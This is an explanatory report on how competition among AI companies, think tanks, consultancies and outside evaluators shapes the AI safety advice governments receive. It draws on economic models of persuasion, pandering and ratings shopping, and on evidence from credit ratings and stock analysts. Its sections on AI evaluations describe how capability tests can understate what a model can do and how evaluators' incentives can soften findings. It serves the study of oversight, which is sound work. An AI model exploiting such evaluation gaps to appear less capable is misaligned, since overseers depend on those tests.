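# How competition among advisors affects the quality of AI safety advice to governments

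## Who advises governments on AI safety and what they compete for

AI safety advice is the information and recommendations that governments receive about the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and how to reduce them. A minister may want to know whether a new AI model could help someone break into a power company's computers, or whether its developer's precautions would prevent that. Government staff can answer only some of these questions. For the rest, governments turn to AI companies, think tanks, consultancies and specialist testing organisations.

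These advisors compete for money, early access to new models, officials' time and recognition. Competition could improve advice, since rivals have a reason to point out each other's mistakes and a client (whoever receives or pays for the advice) can compare several views. It could also make advice worse, because an advisor who fears losing the client to a rival may hurry, or may pander by shading the advice toward what the client already believes or wants. The recipient and the payer are often different parties, because governments use a good deal of advice that somebody else has paid for.

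### The advisors and the government institutes

AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build the models and know the most about them. They also have a conflict of interest, meaning a financial or other stake that could bias an advisor's judgement, whether or not it does. Their position is unusual even among regulated industries. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) points out that technology companies generate and control the data scientists need to judge their products, and fund much of the research.

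Think tanks study policy and publish proposals, mostly without governments having requested them. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) in the United States and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in Britain are two that work on AI. Consultancies, such as the British firm Faculty AI, sell expertise by the project. Outside evaluators, such as METR and Apollo Research, design or run tests of AI models but are neither the models' developers nor part of a government. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, place GovAI, Apollo Research and Faculty AI in a British industry that has created 12,500 jobs and adds more than £1 billion a year to the economy.

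The boundaries between these groups are loose. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US federal government and is a partner in new AI centres with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), fits none of the four descriptions neatly. Academics may hold stakes in companies. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) reports that five of the seventeen people who wrote a 2024 article calling for evidence-based AI policy had for-profit industry affiliations that the article did not disclose.

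The main buyers and users of technical advice in government are the AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced AI models. The institutes also advise on the models' risks. The UK institute's directors address the head of government directly, as in de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

The two most important institutes here have both changed their names. The British government founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. It is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The American institute began as the US AI Safety Institute, inside NIST. According to NIST, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Carvao (2025) interpreted this as a shift in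 emphasis from safety to secure innovation.

It is now NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, with a mandate to be industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing commercial systems. The latest name probably follows from an executive order that the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced on 29 September 2026. *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) reported that the order directs federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in official communications.

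Cavanaugh and Camilleri count ten other countries that have set up similar bodies. In the European Union, the client is usually the European Commission, its executive branch.

### What an evaluation is

Much of the technical advice relies on evaluations, which are structured tests of what an AI model can do or how it behaves. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes one simple kind, based on the game capture the flag. Testers hide a "flag" in a target computer system, give the model a set of tools, and instruct it to find the flag on its own. Scoring needs no human judge, because the model either captures the flag or fails to. The testers then compare the model's results with those of people or other leading models.

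A model that passes a capability test has at least the skills the task demands, but one that fails may still have them, because a better prompt, better tools or extra training might have brought them out. The AI Security Institute says it is an open scientific question how far any evaluation can bring out a system's full capabilities, and it considers the science too young for independent tests to certify a system as safe. The tester makes many choices about which tasks to set and how hard to push the model, and the client sees few of them. If a tester had a reason to prefer a less alarming result, they could produce one without writing anything false.

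It therefore matters who builds the test. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, compares four arrangements. An institute can build an evaluation alone, which protects secrets and independence but takes a lot of staff time. It can hire experts and build one jointly with them, or fund a third party to build one independently. The AI company can also build it; the company knows the model best but has the clearest conflict of interest. Outsiders compete for public money in the second and third arrangements.

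### Contracts, grants, access and credit

Consultancies compete mainly for contracts, and outside evaluators want them too. Under a contract, the client specifies the work and decides whether there will be more of it. Thurnherr and colleagues expect joint work with contractors to be easier for an institute to oversee than grant-funded work. However, an evaluator may also sell to the AI companies whose models it tests, and Thurnherr and colleagues note that one that depends on their repeat business has an incentive to produce favourable assessments. The incentive grows when the evaluator has something else to sell. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) gives the example of a firm that supplies training data to a developer and also ranks that developer's models, and so could profit from writing tests that favour its customer's models. The existence of this incentive does not establish that any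 firm has acted on it.

Grants matter most to academics, think tanks and non-profit evaluators, and come from governments, foundations and AI companies. Recipients design most of the work themselves, which leaves room for experiment but gives the funder less control over quality. They have less need than contractors to please the funder from week to week, but they soon have to apply for another grant.

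One form of access that advisors compete for is access to models, preferably before release. Outside evaluators and the government institutes both need it, and companies grant it voluntarily. The American centre gets it through agreements with developers. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced the first, with Anthropic and OpenAI, and ExecutiveGov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* reports others signed in May 2026 with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The UK institute has no legal power to compel a company to share a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri recount that it lost access in September 2026, when the White House asked the leading developers to withhold new models from the British testers until US agencies had finished their own reviews, and regained it after 17 days. They add that the institute faces growing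 competition from other public bodies and from American non-profits, so a government body can be the advisors' competitor for access as well as their client.

An evaluator who depends on a company's goodwill might soften a harsh finding for fear that the company will give its next model to another evaluator. The agreements make this possible, but they are not evidence of how often it happens.

AI companies and think tanks seek access to officials. The companies already have the models, but they can gain a hearing from a government before it writes rules that affect their costs. In the autumn of 2026, President Trump formed a "Super Intelligence Force" to work on AI policy. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* dates the announcement to the week after the president met the leaders of the largest American AI companies. Few think tanks can get a meeting like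 that, so they mostly have to earn attention by publishing.

Finally, advisors compete for public credit, which goes to whoever the field recognises as having found or proposed something first or best. Think tanks and outside evaluators need it more than consultancies, whose clients may keep their work private. Credit matters more in AI than in older professions because there are few other ways to tell a good evaluator from a poor one. Several interviewees in *Audit Cards* (2025) said that clients and readers judge evaluators informally, from impressions of their work and reputation. Where this happens, credit helps an advisor win the next contract or round of access, which gives it a strong reason to publish early and be noticed.

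### What makes advice good, and when speed helps

Whether competition improves advice depends on what counts as good advice. Good advice is accurate when checked against later facts, includes everything that would change the client's decision, and states how uncertain it is. The advisor is willing to report findings the client would rather not hear, and delivers the advice while the client can still use it.

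One finding shows how advice can do well on some of the five tests and less well on others. In 2026 the AI Security Institute compared open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones, which users can reach only through the developer. On cyber tasks the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as leading closed models released 4 to 7 months before them. Through most of 2025 the gap had been 6 to 10 months. Another team could check the finding's accuracy by repeating the tests. It is complete only for cyber skills, so a client worried about biological weapons would need a different study. A range is better than a single number, but this one shows only how much the models differ and leaves out the chance that the whole method is off. The finding is unwelcome news for officials who were counting on more time before dangerous skills became freely available.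 It will also go out of date within months, as new models appear.

Accuracy is the hardest of the five to establish. If a government acts on a warning and nothing bad happens, the warning may have been right or wrong. If nobody acts and nothing happens, the warning may still have been right about a small risk that didn't occur. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for independent audits of AI companies, suggests checking instead whether different auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence, and having a separate auditor redo an audit with equal access. Other fields use the backcheck, an independent repeat of a sample of an assessor's measurements. These methods catch carelessness and slanted results but can miss an error that every assessor shares.

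Speed can count for or against an advisor. Even a thorough report cannot affect a model's release if it arrives afterwards, and the AI Security Institute has piloted three tiers of testing to deal with short deadlines before release. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting, and the institute rates their accuracy as low. If they turn up something worrying, testers spend another week or two on manual work, including some attempts by specialists to draw out dangerous behaviour. The deepest tier can take several weeks and can add trials that measure how much an AI model helps people with a task compared with existing tools such as internet search. A quick result is useful in this system because the client knows how far to rely on it and a slower test can follow.

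The fastest advisor is sometimes the right one. Thurnherr and colleagues argue that where harm could come soon and no adequate evaluation exists, whoever can build one quickest should do so. An advisor who keeps asking for more research may be careful, but may also be stalling. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* describes a "deny and delay" strategy from earlier regulatory disputes, in which opponents held off meaningful rules until long after the rules were needed.

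*Audit Cards* observes that the time evaluators spend directly affects how thorough they can be. Think tanks face the same trade-off between speed and thoroughness. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reported the CFR's priorities for the Super Intelligence Force by 8 October 2026, within days of the force's announcement. Officials setting up a new body can use suggestions in its first week that would be useless six months later, and an expert with years of prior work may need only a day to write them down. Haste becomes a fault when the advisor sacrifices accuracy or completeness for speed and does not tell the client.

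### Why the evidence has to start elsewhere

No published study appears to measure how competition among advisors changes the quality of AI safety advice. The closest is *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026), which simulates six AI developers, 51 groups of customers, a regulator, funders, a news outlet and one evaluator that publishes scores. In one experiment, the evaluator became a company that took fees from the developers it scored. A paying developer could submit a model several times per round and keep the best score, and it got an early indication of how new tests would weight different skills.

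Keeping the best of several attempts is a form of shopping, which means obtaining several assessments and using only the most favourable. It inflates scores even if every assessment is honest. If each score is the model's true ability plus a random error that follows a bell curve, the best of ten attempts will overshoot the true ability by about one and a half standard deviations on average, and more attempts will increase the overshoot.

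In the two runs where AI models made the developers' decisions, the fee-taking arrangement slightly widened the gap between published scores and customers' satisfaction. Two runs are too few to do more than suggest a direction, and their result on market concentration was the opposite of that in a larger set of rule-based runs. The experiment is also more relevant to how evaluators are paid than to how they compete, since it had only one evaluator. Dave and colleagues list competing evaluators among the things they did not model.

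Other research measures how money influences AI science, but the outcomes it studies are not close measures of the quality of advice. *Open Science, Closed Models* (2026) finds that researchers' funding source explains little of the variation in their use of open models. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) counts citations, but a much-cited paper can be wrong.

In theory, competition could either weaken or improve oversight. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), an early proposal to license private regulators who would compete for AI companies' business, warned that some might skimp on their work to win customers, but expected rivals to watch each other and expose those who did. *Both eyes open* (2023) turned the idea into a formal model, which can show what follows from given incentives but not how real regulators behave.

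Outside observers can rarely tell why advisors act as they do. On 2 November 2026 the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, renamed its AI policy programme "Super Intelligence Policy", about five weeks after the executive order made that the government's term. In *Announcing FAI's Super Intelligence Team*, Hammond gave the technology's rapid progress as the reason. A cynic would say the foundation was adopting its client's vocabulary. The timing fits both explanations, and nobody can observe what the foundation would have called its programme without the order.

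In some other fields, unlike in AI policy, people can check an assessor's accuracy. Investors can compare a credit rating with later defaults, and a second inspector can remeasure a factory's emissions. Researchers in those fields can therefore see how accuracy changed when the number of competitors changed, or when someone else began paying the assessor. How far their findings apply to AI depends on whether AI advisors are paid and checked in similar ways.

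## What economic models predict when advisors compete

Economic models of competing advisors specify what the advisors know and want and what the client can observe. Some predict that competition improves advice and others that it makes advice worse, usually because they differ in one or two assumptions. Most of those assumptions concern facts one can look up about a real market, such as who pays the advisor and who sees the results.

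### Rivals with evidence the client can check

The classic argument for competition comes from the economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, who in 1986 studied decision-makers who rely on interested parties for information. In their model, advisors can withhold evidence but cannot fake it. Suppose a regulator must decide whether a company may release an AI model. The company wants approval, a competitor wants refusal, and both have seen the same test results. The company will present every favourable result and the competitor every unfavourable one, so the regulator sees them all, even though neither advisor cares about the truth. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) summarises the condition for this outcome, which is that at least one advisor must want the truth known, whatever it turns out to be.

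A very alert client could manage with only the company's advice if it knew which tests the company had run. It would treat any missing result as bad news, so the company would publish everything except the very worst results. If a hostile competitor also advises the client, the client doesn't need to know which tests the company ran.

Opposed advisors may also work harder. Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole modelled a client that cannot see how hard its advisors search for evidence and can pay them only according to the final decision. In their model, two advocates for opposite sides either find more evidence than a single impartial investigator would or cost the client less.

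These results weaken quickly if the client cannot check the evidence. If one advisor says "safe" and another says "dangerous", and each would have said so regardless of the evidence, the client learns nothing new. A partial exception is a decision that depends on several questions to which both advisors know the answers. The client can then, in principle, rely on each advisor for the questions where that advisor's interests match its own, but few officials know their advisors' interests well enough to do this.

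Advisors may also all gain from the client believing the same thing, in which case none of them has a reason to supply evidence against it. For example, a government could get independent opinions about a model from ten outside evaluators, but all ten would gain if the government believed that evaluations were worth buying.

### When more advisors cannot make things worse

Gentzkow and Kamenica looked for a condition that would hold whatever the advisors' interests were. In their model, each advisor chooses a test to run in public without knowing what the result will be. The tests cost nothing, and nobody can hide a result. They compare this with collusion, in which the advisors choose their tests together to maximise their joint gain.

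They call the condition "Blackwell-connected". It holds if each advisor, whatever the others reveal, could alone add enough information to bring the client to any better-informed position that the whole group could have reached. The proof supposes that colluding advisors would tell the client more than competing ones do. At least one advisor must then prefer the collusive outcome, or the group would not have chosen it. Under the condition, that advisor could supply the missing information alone, and would already have done so. When the condition fails, there is always some set of advisor interests for which competition leaves the client knowing less than collusion would.

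In their example of failure, two drug companies each have a drug with a 20% chance of being highly effective. Each company can either test its drug in public or stay silent. Half of the customers always buy whichever drug looks better. The rest are cautious and buy only if the better drug is more likely than not to be highly effective. If both companies stay silent, the cautious customers buy nothing and each company sells to 25% of all customers. If both test, the cautious customers buy whenever at least one drug proves highly effective, and each company sells to 34% of all customers on average.

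But a company that tests alone can expect only 20%, because its drug turns out to be poor four times out of five. When that happens, the customers who always buy something go to the silent company, which can expect 40%. Each company therefore does better by staying silent, whatever the other does, and the customers learn nothing. If the two companies colluded, both would test.

The problem is that each company can test only its own drug. If each could also test the other's, it would choose to, and customers could learn everything. AI developers are mostly in the same position, since each has full access only to its own unreleased models. Outside evaluators with equal access to the same models come closer to meeting the condition that any one advisor can find out as much as the whole group, but they would still fail it if each had staff for only a few tests.

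Under that condition, and if all advisors have access to the same tests, Gentzkow and Kamenica find that adding advisors cannot reduce what the client learns in the least informative stable outcome. *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (2020) reaches a more hopeful result for advisors who each describe the quality of their own proposal to a client who picks one. Each advisor discloses more as the number of rivals grows, because a middling impression that may beat one rival will rarely beat twenty. Disclosure becomes complete as the number of rivals approaches infinity. These advisors can disclose part of what they know, whereas the drug companies could only reveal everything or nothing.

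Gentzkow and Kamenica also apply their model to rushed reporting. Two news organisations cover the same event, and each can publish public information at once or take time to add findings of its own. Good reporters need less time for this than weak ones, so a late report shows that its publisher is weak. In the model, only a quarter of organisations have good reporters, so one that publishes at once against a thorough rival will look like the better of the two three times out of four. If both care mostly about their reputations, both will rush. They and their readers would be better off if both were thorough, but either would risk its reputation by being thorough alone. If both care enough about the accuracy of what the public learns, both take their time. An embargo that forbids early publication reduces the problem because readers can no longer judge quality from timing. Economists of science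 have modelled a similar choice between speed and quality for researchers racing to publish.

The model leaves out some things that matter to a government office. Real tests cost money, and advisors who all want the same question answered may each wait for another to pay. Advisors also speak in turn, and one may keep quiet for fear of provoking a rival into revealing more. Gentzkow and Kamenica also assume that the client can absorb everything it receives, but a minister with an hour to spare cannot, so an advisor could hide a rival's finding among useless reports.

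### Pandering to what the client believes

Advisors may pander even when they don't want any particular decision, if the client judges their work by its own opinion. *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast 1993) explains this using an employer who wants to reward workers for finding things out. The employer often has no objective measure of whether they did, so it relies on a supervisor's opinion instead. Workers who can guess that opinion have a reason to move their reports toward it, and larger rewards strengthen that reason. Prendergast showed that a firm may therefore do best to drop incentive pay altogether, accepting less effort in return for more honesty.

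Ewerhart and Schmitz, in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, replied that a firm can use "integrity contracts" to get both effort and truthful reports from a worker. This weakens Prendergast's claim that the trade-off between them is unavoidable. The result depends on pay rules designed for this purpose, so it applies less to a client that simply rehires the advisors who impressed it.

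Gentzkow and Shapiro (2005), in *Media Bias and Reputation*, found the same incentive among news organisations whose readers cannot tell which are reliable. Readers reasonably think better of a source whose reports fit what they already had good grounds to believe. A source that wants a good reputation therefore slants its reports toward its readers' beliefs, even though this can leave everyone worse off, including the sources.

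To see how large the effect can be, suppose the client thinks a system is 80% likely to be safe. Half of the advisors it might hire are experts who are always right, and the other half are right 60% of the time. The client cannot tell which kind it has hired, and assumes that both kinds report what they find.

Experts say "safe" 80% of the time, because that is how often the system is safe. Weaker advisors say it 56% of the time: 48% of the time they correctly pass a safe system (0.8 × 0.6) and 8% of the time they miss a danger (0.2 × 0.4). They say "unsafe" the other 44% of the time, against 20% for the experts. The two kinds are equally common, so the client's opinion of the advisor after each report is:

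- after "safe", the chance that the advisor is an expert is 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.56) = 0.59;
- after "unsafe", it is 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.44) = 0.31.

The advisor started at 0.50. An expert therefore loses standing by reporting a real danger and gains standing by concealing it. The client's reasoning is sound, because weaker advisors do raise more alarms, most of them false.

A client who expects some pandering will discount reassurance, but the problem remains. Suppose the experts stay honest and the weaker advisors care only about their standing. The weaker advisors will suppress alarms until they say "safe" as often as the experts do, because at that point neither answer is better for their standing. Raising their share of "safe" answers from 56% to 80% means suppressing 24 of every 44 alarms, which cuts the chance that a weaker advisor warns the client of a real danger from 60% to 27%.

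Advisors' incentives change if the client may later find out the truth. If the truth comes out, an advisor who was wrong is certainly not an expert, and one who was right has a 0.63 chance of being one (1 / 1.6). With the client who takes reports at face value, an expert who knows that the system is unsafe and says so has a standing of 0.63 if the truth comes out and 0.31 if it does not. If the expert says "safe" instead, their standing is zero if the truth comes out and 0.59 if it does not. Honesty is the better choice when the chance of the truth coming out is above about 31%.

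Feedback does less to make advisors reveal weak evidence. When a weaker advisor's test indicates danger, the chance that the system is unsafe rises only from 20% to 27%. "Safe" is still the advisor's best guess, so it will say "safe" even if the truth is certain to come out. To learn that the test indicated danger, the client would have to ask for a probability or the test results instead of a verdict.

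Competition can reduce bias in advice or increase it. Gentzkow and Shapiro predict less bias where readers receive independent evidence about the truth, and they find that competition between independently owned news organisations can reduce it, because a rival's report can expose a slanted one. The rival must have done its own work, not relied on the same public test. Rivals also make a bad reputation more damaging. An advisor whose standing falls from 0.50 to 0.31 may lose nothing if the client has nobody else to hire, but could lose the next contract if several others are available. By this arithmetic, more competition would mean more pandering where the truth seldom comes out and rivals do not check each other.

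Governments may be especially vulnerable to yes-men. Block (2001), in *Comment on Canice Prendergast's A Theory of "Yes Men"*, argued that yes-men are mainly a government problem, because a firm that listens to them loses money and tends to go bankrupt, while a government faces no such automatic correction. The problem is worse when the advice is about rare disasters, because false reassurance usually goes unnoticed.

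Advisors can also pander in choosing which option to recommend. *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) models an advisor who knows more than the client about several projects and shares the client's interests, except that the advisor ignores the value to the client of choosing none. The advisor then leans toward the project the client will most readily accept, even when another would be better for both. A consultant who is paid only if some proposal goes ahead has this incentive, and may recommend a familiar kind of test over a more useful one that the official might turn down.

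### Shopping for the most favourable result

In 2009, Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp modelled shopping for credit ratings, which are agencies' judgements of how likely a borrower or an investment is to default. Every agency in their model reports truthfully, but the company selling the investment can choose which ratings investors see, and unwary investors take the published one at face value. The less precise the ratings are, the more the company gains from collecting several.

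The harm depends on how many scores the assessed company obtains and which of them it publishes. Suppose several unbiased assessors score the safety of the same system, with higher scores meaning safer. Their errors are independent and again follow a bell curve, with standard deviation *s*. The table shows what happens when the company obtains several scores. "Typical error" is the square root of the average squared error, so it includes both bias and random scatter.

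| What the client sees | Average bias | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| One assessor's score | 0 | 1.00*s* |
| The best of two scores | +0.56*s* | 1.00*s* |
| The best of four scores | +1.03*s* | 1.25*s* |
| The average of all four scores | 0 | 0.50*s* |

If the true score is 60 out of 100 and *s* is 10 points, the best of two scores will average 65.6 and the best of four 70.3. If the company publishes only the highest of four scores, the client can be worse informed than it would be by a single assessment, whereas publishing all four can leave it twice as well informed. A client that knew it was seeing the best of four could subtract 1.03*s*, which would cut the typical error to 0.70*s*. That is better than a single score but worse than seeing all four, and the client can make this correction only if it knows how many assessors the company approached.

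Averaging also works less well if the assessors tend to make the same mistakes. If half the variance in their errors is common to all four, perhaps because they use the same software, the average still has a typical error of 0.79*s*.

*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) models both issuers who shop for favourable ratings and agencies that can rate dishonestly. A credit rating agency posts a fee, examines an investment and shows its proposed rating to the issuer. The issuer pays only if it wants the rating published, so an unfavourable rating earns the agency nothing. Some investors understand these incentives, and others trust whatever rating they see. If an investment defaults and investors learn that the agency rated it highly against its own evidence, they ignore that agency in future.

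The agency inflates a rating when the fee is larger than the loss it expects from damaging its reputation. That expected loss is the chance that the investment will default, given the agency's private bad signal, multiplied by the value of the agency's future business. Suppose the agency's analysis is right 80% of the time, good and bad investments are equally common, and a quarter of bad investments default. After a bad signal, the chance of default is 0.8 × 0.25, or 20%. If its future business is worth $10 million, the agency expects to lose $2 million by lying, so it will lie for any fee above that. Inflated ratings are more likely in a boom, when more investors are trusting and fewer investments fail, and for issuers who bring the agency a lot of business.

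Adding a second agency has mixed effects on honesty. A second good rating is worth less to the issuer than the first, so neither agency can charge as much, and a lower fee is less tempting. But each agency probably has less future business to lose. Bolton and colleagues find the clearer harm in shopping, which continues even if both agencies are honest, because the issuer needs only one approval. An agency that is right 80% of the time will wrongly approve a bad investment 20% of the time. If two such agencies make independent errors, the chance that at least one approves it is 36%.

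Bolton and colleagues find that, for a wide range of assumptions, a market with two agencies is less efficient than a market with one. When they extend the model to two periods, which lets them derive the value of a reputation instead of assuming it, the single agency does better in every case. The result depends on the trusting investors, whom issuers exploit by shopping for ratings. It does not apply to every market for advice. In an earlier model by the same three economists, competition between banks that advised customers about their own products always reduced overselling, because each bank could stand out by giving honest information. The market for ratings also did not correct itself as quickly as Block expected markets to. Moody's, one of the three main agencies, tripled its profits between 2002 and 2006, and the mass downgrades began only in 2007.

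Bolton and colleagues propose three remedies, which deal with different parts of the problem. If the issuer has to pay before it sees the rating, the agency gains nothing by inflating it, but the issuer can still buy several ratings and publish the best. Requiring publication of every rating an issuer requests would stop that, though an issuer could still avoid an agency with a reputation for strictness. An agency that has already been paid also has less reason to be careful, so the third remedy is oversight of the agencies' methods.

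### Five conditions to look for

These models suggest five questions to ask about any group of competing advisors. The importance of each answer depends on the others. For example, publishing all results does little good if every advisor has pandered, and opposed interests among advisors help little if the client cannot check their claims.

- Who chooses the advisor? A company that chooses its own assessor can shop, as AI companies could if they picked their own private regulators. A government that chooses can prevent this kind of shopping, but its advisors may pander to the government instead.
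- Who pays, and when? A fee that depends on the result, or on the hope of more work, rewards agreeable advice. A fixed fee in advance removes the link to the result, but leaves the client needing some other way to make sure that the advisor does the work properly.
- Does the client see every result? It needs the unfavourable ones, and it also needs to know how many assessments somebody started.
- Does the truth come out later? It has to come out often enough, and while the advisor still has a reputation to lose.
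- Do the advisors' interests differ? Competition exposes an omission only if some rival would gain by pointing it out and has enough access to do so.

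## Credit ratings, pollution audits and car inspections

Where researchers could check the accuracy of assessments, competition made them worse in some markets and better in others. In one experiment in India, some auditors worked under two sets of rules at the same time.

### Bond ratings as Fitch grew

Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) long dominated the rating of American corporate bonds. Fitch, founded in 1913, became a serious rival only after new managers recapitalised it in 1989 and it combined with three other agencies between 1997 and 2000. Its share of bond ratings in the median industry rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third by 2007.

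Fitch's average share of ratings rose from 17% in 1995–2000 to 42% in 2001–2006 in real estate, but only from 12% to 15% in air, water and road transport. In *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, Becker and Milbourn (2011) used these differences between industries to estimate how competition affected the two older agencies' ratings.

When Fitch's share was 14 percentage points higher (one standard deviation), about one company in five had a rating one step better, such as A instead of A-. After Becker and Milbourn allowed for each company's accounts and its usual rating, the figure was about one in nine, significant only at the 10% level. The increases were larger for companies with a lot of debt, which gain the most from a good rating.

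Investors could in principle discount inflated ratings, but the ratings also became less informative. The link between a bond's rating and its yield (the return investors demand for holding it) was about a third weaker in an industry and year in which Fitch's share was high (31%) than in one in which it was low (13%).

The evidence on defaults looks more striking but is less reliable. In one comparison, when Fitch's share was low, companies that S&P rated "speculative grade", the riskier part of the scale, were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as "investment grade" companies. When Fitch's share was high, they were only 2.2 times as likely.

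Inflated ratings can't easily explain all of that change. If an agency promotes its strongest speculative-grade companies to investment grade, the default rate should rise in both groups, because the promoted companies are safer than those they leave behind and riskier than those they join. Becker and Milbourn's coefficients imply that the investment-grade default rate did rise, from about 0.3% to 0.5%, but the speculative-grade rate fell from about 2.4% to 1.0%. This comparison did not control for the year, and Fitch's share was highest in the later years, which may have had fewer defaults. When Becker and Milbourn let the predictive power of ratings vary by year and industry, the estimated effect of Fitch's share roughly halved and was significant only at the 10% level. This test was imprecise because the data included fewer than 200 defaults.

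Fitch did not pick its industries at random, so something else could have caused both its growth and the higher ratings. Becker and Milbourn found no sign that Fitch grew faster where companies were borrowing more or earning more. The other two agencies tended to rate the bonds that Fitch rated slightly lower than other bonds, the opposite of what one would expect if Fitch had simply gone where ratings were high. Becker and Milbourn also predicted Fitch's later share in each industry from its 1995 share alone. This method again linked competition to higher ratings, but the size of the estimate varied too much to rely on.

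Shopping is an unlikely explanation, because S&P and Moody's rate almost every publicly issued corporate bond in the United States whether or not the issuer pays, so a company can't hide a poor rating by declining to buy it. Becker and Milbourn think it more likely that a third competitor reduced the future profits that S&P and Moody's could expect from a good reputation, giving them less reason to protect it. The model by Bolton and colleagues includes the same danger. But Becker and Milbourn had no figures for the agencies' fees or revenue in each industry, so they could not check whether those profits had fallen.

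Economists disagree about whether competition pushes agencies to inflate ratings. The opposing view is that an agency will not sacrifice its reputation to please a customer. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bae, Kang and Wang, 2015) examines this view using the same measure of Fitch's market share. The Fitch study also excludes mortgage-backed investments, so it is not direct evidence about the ratings that failed in the financial crisis.

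### Stricter rivals and rivals paid by investors

The effect of a new competitor may depend on how it tries to win business. Fitch rated bonds on average 0.2 steps higher than S&P and Moody's rated the same bonds, which would have made Fitch attractive to issuers.

Doherty, Kartasheva and Phillips (2012) found that when S&P began rating insurance companies, it applied stricter standards than A.M. Best, until then the only agency in that market. According to Becker and Milbourn, who cite an earlier version of the study, the move from one agency to two improved the content of the ratings. That conclusion depends on a particular model of what each insurer's rating should have been. S&P's strictness may have attracted customers because a strong insurer could use an S&P rating to distinguish itself from weaker insurers with the same A.M. Best rating.

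Rating agencies don't always give higher ratings when a lenient competitor enters the market. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, which covers ratings of governments' debt from 2000 to 2016, finds that S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share but lower ones after a fourth agency, DBRS, did, even though DBRS seems to have been fairly lenient. Pressure from regulators made the agencies less likely to inflate ratings to win business.

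Rating agencies once charged investors. Becker and Milbourn note that they switched to charging issuers in the early 1970s, when cheap photocopying was spreading and investors could easily share a rating that only one of them had bought. Some agencies still charge investors, and Xia (2014) found that competition from one of them improved the ratings of an issuer-paid agency. Strobl and Xia had earlier compared an issuer-paid and an investor-paid agency's ratings of the same companies. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business to lose. The investor-paid agency didn't depend on issuers for revenue, so it had less reason to match a generous rating.

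### Stock analysts after their employers merged

Stock analysts' forecasts of company profits are too high on average. Although investors want accurate forecasts, the companies want optimistic ones, and an analyst's employer may hope to sell those companies other services, such as help issuing shares.

*Competition and Bias* (Hong and Kacperczyk, 2010) used mergers between brokerage houses, the firms that employ the analysts, to test whether competition reduces this optimism. If two houses each have an analyst covering the same oil company, the merged house usually needs only one. Analysts elsewhere who cover that company then have one fewer competitor, for a reason unrelated to the company's prospects. For example, when Paine Webber bought Kidder Peabody in 1994, their coverage overlapped on 234 stocks, and their combined staff of analysts fell from 101 to 57.

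Hong and Kacperczyk found fifteen such mergers between 1980 and 2005, affecting 948 stocks. They measured how forecasts changed from the year before each merger to the year after, and compared this with the change for similar stocks that the merger did not affect. The affected stocks lost about one analyst each, and the average forecast became more optimistic by 0.15% of the share price. For a $50 share, that is an extra 7.5 cents of predicted annual profit, on top of a typical overestimate of about $1.35. The effect was much larger for stocks with five or fewer analysts.

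Analysts at other brokerage houses also became more optimistic, so the result cannot be due only to the merged houses keeping their more optimistic analysts. Comparing stocks that had many analysts with stocks that had few would have missed most of the effect. That method shows optimism rising by at most 0.02% of the share price for each analyst lost, probably because analysts prefer to cover companies they already feel positive about.

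One explanation is that a larger group of analysts is more likely to include one independent enough to publish bad news, and the others then look foolish if they ignore it. Hong and Kacperczyk give the example of Meredith Whitney, a little-known analyst who warned in October 2007 that Citibank might go bankrupt. More than twenty analysts covered the bank, and others turned negative after Whitney did. A larger group also costs a company more to keep quiet. If only one analyst reports bad news, that analyst gets all the attention for it, however many others stay silent, so the company has to offer each of ten analysts about as much as it would offer a single one.

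Less optimistic forecasts are not necessarily more accurate. *Does Competition Induce Hardworking or Herding?* points out that competition may make analysts research more thoroughly, but may also make them afraid to stand out, so they rely on the same public information and neglect their own.

The benefit of competition can be narrow. In a later study, *Does Crowdsourced Research Discipline Sell-Side Analysts?*, Jame, Markov and Wolfe (2017) examined Estimize, an open platform that collects short-term profit forecasts from the public. After Estimize added a company, professional analysts' short-term forecasts for it became less biased and more accurate than those for similar companies. Bias fell more where few professionals covered the company and where Estimize's forecasts were good. The professionals' longer-range forecasts and investment recommendations were as biased as before. Estimize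 didn't offer long-range forecasts, so nobody could use it to show that the professionals' were too optimistic.

### Car inspections in New York State

Most American states that test cars' exhaust emissions leave the testing to private businesses. Pierce and Snyder, in *Discretion and Manipulation by Experts*, counted 27 states that license several private firms, 11 that run the testing themselves, one that does both and one that licenses a private monopoly. Where there are several firms, a motorist who wants a pass can choose which one does the test.

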